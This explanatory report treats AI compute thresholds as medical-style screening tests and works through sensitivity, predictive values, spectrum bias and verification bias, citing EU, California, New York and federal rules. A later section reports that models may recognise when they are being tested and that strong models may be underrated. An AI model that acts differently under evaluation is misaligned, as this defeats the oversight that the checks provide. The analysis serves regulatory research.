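# Spectrum bias and verification bias in compute-based screening of AI models

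## Compute thresholds described as screening tests

A compute threshold is a rule for deciding which AI models get closer scrutiny, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers can count or estimate this number. Several laws and proposals set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations and impose duties such as safety testing and incident reporting on developers whose models exceed it.

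Doctors use similar rules when they screen patients. A screening test is a cheap measurement taken on many people to identify the few who should have a slower, more expensive examination. A mammogram, for example, identifies women who may need a biopsy. Researchers in diagnostic medicine have worked out how to report the accuracy of these tests and how those reports can be wrong. Two of the errors they describe may well affect compute thresholds. Spectrum bias comes from evaluating a screening test on one kind of population and then using it on another. Verification bias comes from giving the full examination mostly to the cases that the test flagged.

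### Training compute and FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an NVIDIA A100 processor running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. One such chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

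The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate the total. A developer can start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the product is about 10^23 FLOP. The alternative is to start from the model itself. For dense language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a short formula is close enough:

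training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how the parameters should change. One model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so training it took about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1/130 of 10^25. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens.

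The formula is simpler than the rules about which compute to count. The Commission asks for cumulative compute, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer discarded. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and, when a developer uses distillation (training one model on another's outputs), the compute that went into the parent model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main pre-training run. They argue that the known statistical relations between compute and performance hold for pre-training, and that re-measuring after every round of fine-tuning is impractical. They also acknowledge that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, so either count can miss much of what a model can do.

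The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which could put it on either side of the European threshold. For most models this hardly matters. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 30% increase takes a little over two months.

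### The thresholds in law and in proposals

As of December 2026 the main lines sit at two values, a factor of ten apart.

- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a figure that still stands in the July 2026 text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page.
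- California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*.
- New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 line in the amended version that the governor signed on 27 March 2026.
- Illinois has enacted the 10^26 line too, in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and postpones many of its duties to 2028, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.
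- The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also use 10^26, counting later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).
- The AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposes 10^25 in its Advanced AI Framework, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

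The European rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In the United States, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Act would override the three state laws, as would a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Anthropic has since promised to revise its draft's wording on state laws.

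None of these regimes relies on the compute figure alone. In the EU, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. California reserves its strictest rules for developers with large revenues, and New York and Illinois have followed it. Most of the duties may therefore not apply to a model above the threshold, or may apply to one below it. In what follows, a "flagged" model is one above the compute threshold and an "unflagged" model is one below it, whether or not the duties apply.

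### A cheap measure before a costly one

Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid takes specialists, time and deep access to the model. No regulator could do this for every model released. The standard solution to this kind of problem is two-stage screening, which applies an easy measure to every case and uses the result to choose which cases get the full assessment.

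Heim and Koessler favor compute as a screening measure because it is easy to measure and correlates with capability. A developer can forecast it before training begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Because compute tracks cost, the burden falls mainly on companies that can afford it. Other measures, such as direct tests of capability or estimates of risk, track danger more closely but are difficult to obtain early. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter" and should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must finally adopt.

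In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also propose using training compute to identify models for further scrutiny. They call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would base decisions about extra safety measures mainly on capability thresholds, which specify the capabilities that would make a model too dangerous without those measures. Risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, would inform the capability thresholds. In principle, risk thresholds are a better basis for decisions, but current risk estimates are too unreliable to use this way.

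This resembles medical screening, with the compute figure as the mammogram and the fuller capability assessment as the biopsy. This report calls that assessment the reference evaluation, and calls a model hazardous if it has whatever dangerous capability the screen is meant to detect.

The comparison with medical screening is imperfect because a false positive under the AI Act leads to more than an unnecessary evaluation. A woman with a suspicious mammogram gets a further examination, and her treatment depends on the result. Under the Act, the duty to evaluate a model takes effect at the same time as duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold must meet them all unless it successfully contests the classification. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures at this stage, provided that a developer can drop them later if they prove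 unnecessary.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a regulator could give the reference evaluation to every one of 200 models, flagged or not, and found 20 of them hazardous. The numbers are hypothetical. Sorting the models by both the compute threshold and the evaluation gives four groups:

| | Hazardous | Non-hazardous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (above the threshold) | 16 | 18 | 34 |
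| Unflagged (below the threshold) | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

This table gives four measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous models that the threshold flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-hazardous models that it leaves unflagged, 162 of 180, or 90%. Both divide by a column total, whereas the predictive values divide by a row total. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged models that are hazardous, 16 of 34, or 47%, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged models that are not hazardous, 162 of 166, or about 98%.

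These figures measure different things, and a good value for one can hide a bad value for another. The 98% negative predictive value is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rule that flagged nothing would score 90% in this population, where 180 of the 200 models are harmless. For someone who wants to know how many dangerous models the rule misses, sensitivity is the more useful figure, and here the rule misses one in five. A developer just above the threshold who wonders whether the paperwork serves any purpose will care more about the positive predictive value.

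Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 can only add flagged models, so within a fixed population sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. Extra conditions have the opposite effect because they can only remove models. If 4 of the 16 flagged hazardous models came from developers with revenues below $500 million, a law that reserved its main duties for larger companies would reach 12 of the 20 hazardous models, and its effective sensitivity would fall from 80% to 60%.

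The measures also require different evaluations. A regulator can calculate the positive predictive value by evaluating only the 34 flagged models, which fills in the top row. Calculating sensitivity also requires knowing about the 4 missed models in the bottom row, and a regulator can find those only by evaluating models that were not flagged. Heim and Koessler suggest raising a threshold if the models above it turn out to pose limited risks, and that evidence comes from the top row alone.

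### Why predictive values depend on prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all models in the population that are hazardous, 10% in the example. Sensitivity and specificity each describe a single column, so making one column longer and the other shorter does not by itself change them. The predictive values mix the two columns and do change. The formulas are:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

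negative predictive value = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

With sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 90%, the same threshold applied to 200 models gives these results:

| Prevalence | Hazardous and flagged | Non-hazardous and flagged | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 19 | 30% | 99% |
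| 10% | 16 | 18 | 47% | 98% |
| 50% | 80 | 10 | 89% | 82% |

Calculating the positive predictive value is quicker with odds. The threshold flags 80% of hazardous models and 10% of the others, so a flag multiplies the odds that a model is hazardous by eight. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, which gives the 47% in the table. For the same threshold at a prevalence of 1%, they rise from 1 to 99 to 8 to 99. The positive predictive value is then about 7.5%, or roughly twelve false alarms for every hazardous model flagged.

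This is a practical difficulty for AI models because the population changes fast. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the number of notable models above the 10^26 threshold will grow from about 30 in 2027 to more than 200 in 2030. The positive predictive value of a flag will fall if most of the new models are routine commercial systems, and rise if dangerous capabilities become common at that scale. Either way, a value measured on 2026 models would be a poor guide to 2030.

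There is also some freedom in choosing the population. The guidelines offer one possible boundary, since the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model starts at 10^23 FLOP, but a different boundary would give a different specificity for the same rule. Suppose 1,800 tiny, harmless, unflagged models are added to the 200 in the example. Specificity rises from 90% to 99%, because 1,962 of the 1,980 non-hazardous models are now unflagged. The threshold still flags 16 hazardous models and misses 4. Prevalence falls to 1%, but the positive predictive value is still 47%, compared with 7.5% in the calculation that held specificity fixed. The fixed-specificity calculation holds only if the models within each column stay much the same as the columns grow or shrink.

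### Spectrum bias and verification bias

Spectrum bias is the error of applying accuracy figures from one mix of cases to a different mix. A compute threshold that caught nearly every hazardous model when all of them were very large could have much lower sensitivity once small models acquired the same capabilities.

Verification bias is error in a screening test's measured accuracy that arises when the test's result affects which cases get the reference evaluation. If evaluators examine most models above a compute threshold and few below it, most of the hazardous models below it go uncounted, and the threshold looks more sensitive than it is.

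Policy writers use their own terms for threshold errors. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold may be "overinclusive" and a high one "underinclusive", and the Center for Data Innovation also writes of over-inclusion and under-inclusion. The medical terms "spectrum bias" and "verification bias" do not appear to be used for compute thresholds, so applying them here is an inference from the medical literature. The arithmetic carries over because a two-by-two table works the same way for tumours and AI models. The size of either kind of error has to be measured on AI models, since studies of patients cannot establish it.

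## What the screen is meant to detect

Before anyone can measure either error on AI models, someone has to decide what makes a model hazardous. In the two-by-two table, 20 models were already identified as hazardous. Medical researchers use the term "target condition" for the disease or state a test is meant to detect, and they define sensitivity and specificity in relation to it, as *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* explains. A mammogram has one sensitivity for breast cancer and another, presumably much lower, for lung cancer. Likewise, a compute threshold has no defined accuracy until someone names a target condition, and its accuracy can differ between targets.

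AI laws and proposals suggest three main targets for compute-based screening: capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, a fixed dangerous capability such as expert-level help with a biological attack, and actual harm.

### Matching the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act uses a relative standard. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The recital's reasoning is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. This is sensible up to a point, since nobody knows in advance everything a new model can do, and unfamiliar dangers will probably appear first in the most capable models.

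Someone still has to turn the phrase into a measurement. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested a method to the European Commission's research service. They collected the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models:

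| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. To get a model's score, the regulator multiplies each result by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The regulator picks a reference model and uses its score as the cut-off. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the illustrative reference, the cut-off is 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the cut-off every six months and accept that some models will then no longer count as having high-impact capabilities.

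A model can therefore stop counting as hazardous without changing, and this affects the threshold's measured accuracy. In the example of 200 models, the threshold flagged 34, including 16 of the 20 hazardous ones. Suppose the regulator raises the capability cut-off, and all 4 of the missed models and 10 of the 16 flagged hazardous models fall below it. The threshold now flags all 6 remaining hazardous models, so its sensitivity rises from 80% to 100%. Its positive predictive value falls from 47% to 18%, because only 6 of the 34 flagged models are still hazardous. When a compute threshold stays fixed while the capability cut-off rises, its sensitivity will tend to rise and its positive predictive value will tend to fall, since the most advanced models of any year are usually among the largest.

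The drift could be fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The compute threshold has not changed. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

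### A fixed dangerous capability

The alternative is to name a task and ask whether a model can do it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists, among other things, "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how an evaluator might test the biological case. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, with and without access to the model, and the evaluator measures how much the model raises their success rate.

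A model that could give this help in 2025 can still give it in 2027, however far the frontier has moved. A fixed capability is therefore the better target for measuring whether a threshold is getting better or worse at finding dangerous models. Using this target also requires a separate table for each capability. Anthropic's framework names four risk categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The same threshold might catch 19 of 20 models that can automate research but only 10 of 20 that can help with a biological weapon, and a single figure for "dangerous capabilities" would not show this difference.

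Even fixed standards depend on context and can be hard to apply. California's definition excludes risks from information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so the verdict on a model depends partly on what else a novice could find. Evaluators also have trouble determining when a model has reached a given capability level. Anthropic set such levels in advance in its safety policy, but reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

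*Dichotomization of the reference standard* (Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2018) simulated expert panels that had to declare every patient diseased or healthy, even when the result was ambiguous, to show how this can bias the estimated accuracy of the test under study. A more accurate table would have a third column for models that the evaluators could not classify.

### Actual harm

The laws ultimately aim to prevent harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. But harm depends on much besides the model. Heim and Koessler mention the number and capacity of malicious actors and society's ability to deal with attacks. A model that finds software flaws does less damage once defenders have patched them, which is also the best argument against keeping a capability standard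 the same forever.

Harm is a poor target for measuring accuracy because catastrophes are rare and screening can help prevent them. If no catastrophe has happened, no models count as hazardous, and sensitivity is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If a threshold flags a dangerous model and its developer adds safeguards that stop an attack, no harm occurs and the model counts as a false positive. If such safeguards prevented every catastrophe among the flagged models, the threshold's positive predictive value would be zero.

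Lesser harms are common enough to be counted, but compute may be a poor way to screen for them. According to the National Law Review, new EU prohibitions on AI systems for producing realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. They depend on a system's purpose. The image model in the Commission's worked example used about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold.

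### One model, several verdicts

A hypothetical model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train would be at half the European threshold and a twentieth of the Californian one. It is unflagged under both, so it always belongs in the bottom row of the table, but its column depends on what the screen is meant to detect.

Suppose a model scores 75% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 60% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval. The formula gives 1.95 + 1.64 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25 ≈ 1.50, above the GPT-4o cut-off of 0.99. Suppose also that its developer trained it heavily on biology and that it gave novices expert-level help with a biological weapon in a reference evaluation, but that nobody has yet misused it.

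| Target condition | Does the model have it? | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the most advanced models, cut-off 0.99 | Yes | Hazardous and unflagged, a miss |
| Matches the most advanced models, cut-off later raised to 3.0 | No | Non-hazardous and unflagged, correct |
| Expert-level help with a biological weapon | Yes | Hazardous and unflagged, a miss |
| Actual harm | Not so far | Non-hazardous and unflagged, correct until someone misuses it |
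| More than 10^26 operations | No | Non-hazardous and unflagged, correct by definition |

Two people could agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about whether the threshold had failed. A fixed dangerous capability seems the most useful target for judging whether a threshold protects the public. From here on, "hazardous" means having such a capability, unless another target is named.

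### When compute defines the target

The last row of the table is circular. California uses the 10^26 threshold to define which foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) are frontier models, so screening foundation models at that threshold finds every frontier model and flags nothing else. Sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, but they would also be 100% if the definition and the screen both used 10^20 or 10^30, so these figures don't show whether the screen detects dangerous models.

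Other parts of the law are circular in the same way. California defines both "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" by reference to frontier models. If the hypothetical model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP helped someone kill 60 people, the deaths would not count as a critical safety incident, because no frontier model was involved. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. An analyst who used these summaries to fill the hazardous column would find practically every case above 10^26 FLOP and might conclude that the threshold misses nothing. The law does encourage developers of frontier models to report incidents with their smaller models, although its definition of an incident, read literally, excludes them.

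The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. That finding only makes sense if catastrophic risk has a meaning independent of compute.

Medical researchers call the general problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that it arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard used to judge it, and that it makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In one of the paper's examples, researchers studied how well X-rays and CT scans detect a malfunctioning brain shunt, a tube that drains fluid. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. The Californian definition resembles a more extreme case. *The methodological quality of three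 foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises research on how police detect drug impairment, in which the field sobriety test served as both index test and reference test.

EU law leaves more room for independent evidence, because its compute figure creates only a rebuttable presumption. However, the provider bears the burden of proof (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). If the provider does nothing, the model keeps its classification without anyone having measured its capabilities. Even when the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the Act's *Annex XIII* requires it to consider training compute among other criteria. An official list of models with systemic risk would therefore partly reflect compute, making it a contaminated reference standard for a compute screen.

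Even a little contamination can inflate the threshold's apparent accuracy. Suppose the evaluators of the 200 models are unsure about five of them and decide by training compute. They label two of the four missed hazardous models safe because they are small, and three of the 18 false alarms hazardous because they are large. The threshold now appears to catch 19 of 21 hazardous models and to leave 164 of 179 harmless ones unflagged. These labeling errors alone raise its apparent sensitivity from 80% to 90% and its apparent specificity from 90% to 92%.

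### Why the reference evaluation makes mistakes

An evaluation that ignored compute would still misclassify some models. Pathologists misread some biopsies, but the tissue they examine is either cancerous or not, whereas an AI evaluator has to draw out a model's capabilities through the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. Evaluators call this elicitation. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, has observed that models which fail a task without tools or examples often succeed with a better set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which discusses that observation, concludes that a capability claim that doesn't state its elicitation conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

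How much poor elicitation matters depends on what the screen is meant to detect. Hobbhahn and colleagues ask for only a modest set of tools in their tests of autonomous work, because they need to rank models and can do so without eliciting each model's best performance. If poor elicitation lowers every score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. It matters more in a test for a fixed capability, because a model that falls just short may succeed for a determined attacker with better tools. Developers may also have a motive to elicit poorly if a low score exempts them from legal duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues think deliberately poor elicitation would be harder on question-and-answer tests, where the regulator can specify the whole procedure, than on tests in which the model works with tools.

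Further training can change the answer as well. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137, a figure given in *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes from changes to the models themselves, not from poor elicitation, but it shows how quickly a verdict on an early version can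 go out of date. The AI Act's recital acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after its release.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of this awareness across 37 open models. Only 1 of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was statistically significant, so a model that looks aware on one measure may not on another. The study also found, across 35 models, that adding an explicit cue that the model was being tested helped weak models and hurt strong ones that had been trained to follow instructions. If tests of dangerous capabilities work the same way, evaluators will be more likely to underrate the strong models.

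Specialised models pose the opposite risk. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a stepwise procedure that begins by excluding any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. This would exclude a protein-design model that cannot read English questions, even if it could contribute to a weapon. They warn that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities, and *Annex XIII* mentions separate thresholds for different kinds of input and output. The format of a test may mislead even for chat models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts, from results on other safety properties, that multiple-choice tests will misstate chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, though the study did not test this directly.

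### How those mistakes change the estimated sensitivity

Multiplying the original table by five avoids fractions of a model and gives 1,000 models, of which 100 are hazardous. The threshold flags 80 of the hazardous models, so its true sensitivity is still 80%. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless models. Every model receives the reference evaluation, though far fewer do in practice, and the evaluation wrongly classifies 20 of the 100 hazardous models as harmless.

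| Where the evaluation's misses fall | Hazardous models found above the threshold | Hazardous models found below it | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misses | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 20 misses, unrelated to compute | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 20 misses, 16 of them below the threshold | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| 20 misses, all above the threshold | 60 | 20 | 75% |

If the evaluation's misses are unrelated to compute, it overlooks a fifth of the hazardous models on each side of the threshold, and the ratio between the two groups stays the same. If the misses are concentrated among small models, the evaluation overlooks most of the hazardous models below the threshold. An evaluator would then report that the threshold misses one hazardous model in 20, when it misses one in five. If the misses are concentrated among large models, as the results on test awareness might suggest, the threshold looks slightly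 worse than it is.

The general formula makes the condition explicit. Let *a* be the share of flagged hazardous models that the evaluation recognises, and *b* the same share for unflagged ones:

estimated sensitivity = (sensitivity × *a*) / [sensitivity × *a* + (1 − sensitivity) × *b*]

If *a* equals *b*, they cancel. With *a* = 95% and *b* = 20%, the estimate is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.04), or 95%.

The cancellation protects only sensitivity. When misses are unrelated to compute, the positive predictive value still appears to fall from 47% to 38%, because 16 of the flagged hazardous models now count as false alarms. The cancellation also doesn't help when the evaluation errs in the other direction. Suppose it finds all 100 hazardous models but also wrongly labels a random 2% of the 900 harmless ones as hazardous. That adds 18 models to the hazardous group, about 16 of them unflagged, and the estimated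 sensitivity drops to about 69%. Because there are so many harmless models, a small rate of false positives in the evaluation can distort the sensitivity estimate more than a large rate of misses.

A similar problem arose during the COVID-19 pandemic. A study described by Pavlou and colleagues used a single PCR test as the reference standard for chest CT and found that CT had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 25%. PCR can miss early infections, so some of CT's apparent false positives may have been infected patients, and the researchers acknowledged that the true specificity could be higher. Likewise, some of a compute threshold's apparent false positives may be models with hazardous capabilities that evaluators failed to elicit.

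Shared mistakes also matter when a regulator compares two screens. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference standard strongly biased the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test's errors closely tracked the reference's errors and the other's did not. The same bias could arise if a regulator compared a compute threshold with a cheap benchmark, using a full evaluation as the reference. The benchmark and the full evaluation would both tend to underrate models whose capabilities are hard to elicit, and their agreement would make the benchmark look like the better screen even where both were wrong.

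## How spectrum bias changes a screen's accuracy

A compute threshold may flag a larger share of some kinds of hazardous model than of others, so its sensitivity depends on which models the evaluators study. This would be true even if the reference evaluation were perfect.

The sensitivity and specificity of a medical test also depend on the group of people tested. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons for this. Most tests apply a cut-off to something that varies continuously, and the same disease can be mild in one population and severe in another. Medical researchers took some time to accept that accuracy varies in this way. According to the paper, Ledley and Lusted, early theorists of diagnosis, thought that sensitivity and specificity depended on the biology of the disease but not on who was tested, so a test would catch the same share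 of sick people in a village surgery as in a large hospital, apart from chance.

### From a warning to a measurement

In their classic paper *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can look falsely good unless researchers try it on a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people. Their examples included two tests that had seemed promising at first but later disappointed: the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a protein that some cancers release into the blood, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which uses a dye to look for bacterial infection. Ransohoff and Feinstein did not use the term "spectrum bias", but *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces it to their discussion of the range of patients in a study.

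The problem is easiest to see when a study compares obvious cases with obvious non-cases. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine researchers evaluating a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic, where almost everyone is either clearly pregnant or a friend or relative who clearly isn't. The test would do worse in the wider community, which includes women in very early pregnancy. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, call the two extremes the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". Too many severe cases inflate sensitivity, and too many very healthy controls inflate specificity. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 accuracy studies. Those that recruited patients and controls separately tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold, compared with those that recruited everyone from one population.

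Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues measured the effect in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992). They studied the urinary dipstick, a strip that reacts to nitrite, which many bacteria produce, and to leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from white blood cells. The study enrolled 366 consecutive adults whose clinicians had ordered a urine test at a city emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before testing, the clinicians wrote down each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then did a dipstick test and a bacterial culture for every patient. The dipstick counted as positive if it reacted to either substance, and more than 100,000 colony-forming units of bacteria per millilitre counted as an infection.

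Clinicians had estimated the probability of infection at above 50% for 107 patients, who had many of the characteristic symptoms. The dipstick detected 92% of infections in this group, but only 56% among the other 259 patients. The strip, laboratory and definition of infection were the same for both groups, so they cannot explain the gap. Selective checking cannot explain it either, because every patient had the culture.

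A doctor who applied the 92% figure to patients with vague symptoms would expect the strip to miss about 8% of their infections, but it misses more than 40%. Doctors also need a test most for these patients, because symptoms alone do not show whether they have an infection.

The same thing happens outside medicine. Kane reports in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* that, in a laboratory study, police officers trained to recognise drug use were worse at spotting people on a low dose than people on a high dose of the same drug. The accuracy figures highlighted in the study came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

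### "Bias" or "effect"

Some researchers object to the word "bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", a name Mulherin and Miller had argued for in 2002, because a test's performance inherently varies between subgroups. In the dipstick results, for example, 92% and 56% are both valid estimates for their own groups, and a study that reports both gives doctors what they need.

Errors arise when someone uses one group's accuracy figures for another group. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) call a variation in sensitivity or specificity a bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios, the factors by which a positive or negative result multiplies the odds of disease. They reserve the word for these cases because a doctor who does not use the figures for the appropriate group will get the patient's probability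 of disease wrong. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and the negative one is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity.

Unless a yes-or-no screen is useless, its two likelihood ratios together determine its sensitivity and specificity exactly. So if sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one of the ratios changes too, though the change may be too small to detect or to matter.

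A compute threshold shows a spectrum effect if it catches a larger share of hazardous general-purpose language models than of hazardous protein-design models. If a regulator quotes the share for language models as the sensitivity of a rule that screens both kinds of model, that is spectrum bias.

### Overall figures are weighted averages

Accuracy studies tend to report averages over broad populations, as Willis points out in *Spectrum bias* (2008), and an average can be wrong for a practice with a different mix of patients. The arithmetic is simple. Divide the models into classes within which the threshold performs about equally well, such as general-purpose language models or protein-design models. Then:

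overall sensitivity = the sum over classes of (the class's share of all hazardous models × sensitivity in that class)

overall specificity = the sum over classes of (the class's share of all non-hazardous models × specificity in that class)

The two sums use different weights, so one class can dominate the sensitivity while another dominates the specificity. Elie and Coste's data on the Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer and the changes that precede it, show how misleading this can be. Some of the 1,781 women in their data were attending for routine smears, and doctors had referred the others to a clinic because of abnormalities on earlier smears. The bottom row of the table applies the two formulas to the rows above it.

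| Setting | Women with the condition | Women without it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 70 | 1,250 | 70% | 94% |
| Referral clinic | 285 | 176 | 93% | 60% |
| Both together | 355 | 1,426 | 88% | 90% |

The smear was not a good all-round test in either setting, though the combined figures make it look like one. The combined sensitivity of 88% mostly reflects the referral clinic, which supplied 80% of the women with the condition. The combined specificity of 90% mostly reflects routine screening, which supplied 88% of the women without the condition. A health service that quoted the combined sensitivity for its screening programme would overstate the programme's sensitivity by 18 percentage points.

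Part of the gap between the settings came from the pathologists reading the smears. When they didn't know the woman's history, sensitivity was 75% and specificity 92% in routine screening, compared with 89% and 77% in the clinic. A FLOP count is less open to this kind of influence, so differences in a threshold's accuracy should mostly reflect differences between the models.

### Why correcting for prevalence is not enough

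Prevalence does not appear in either formula. If the number of harmless models doubles in every class, only the predictive values change, and anyone who knows the new prevalence can recalculate them.

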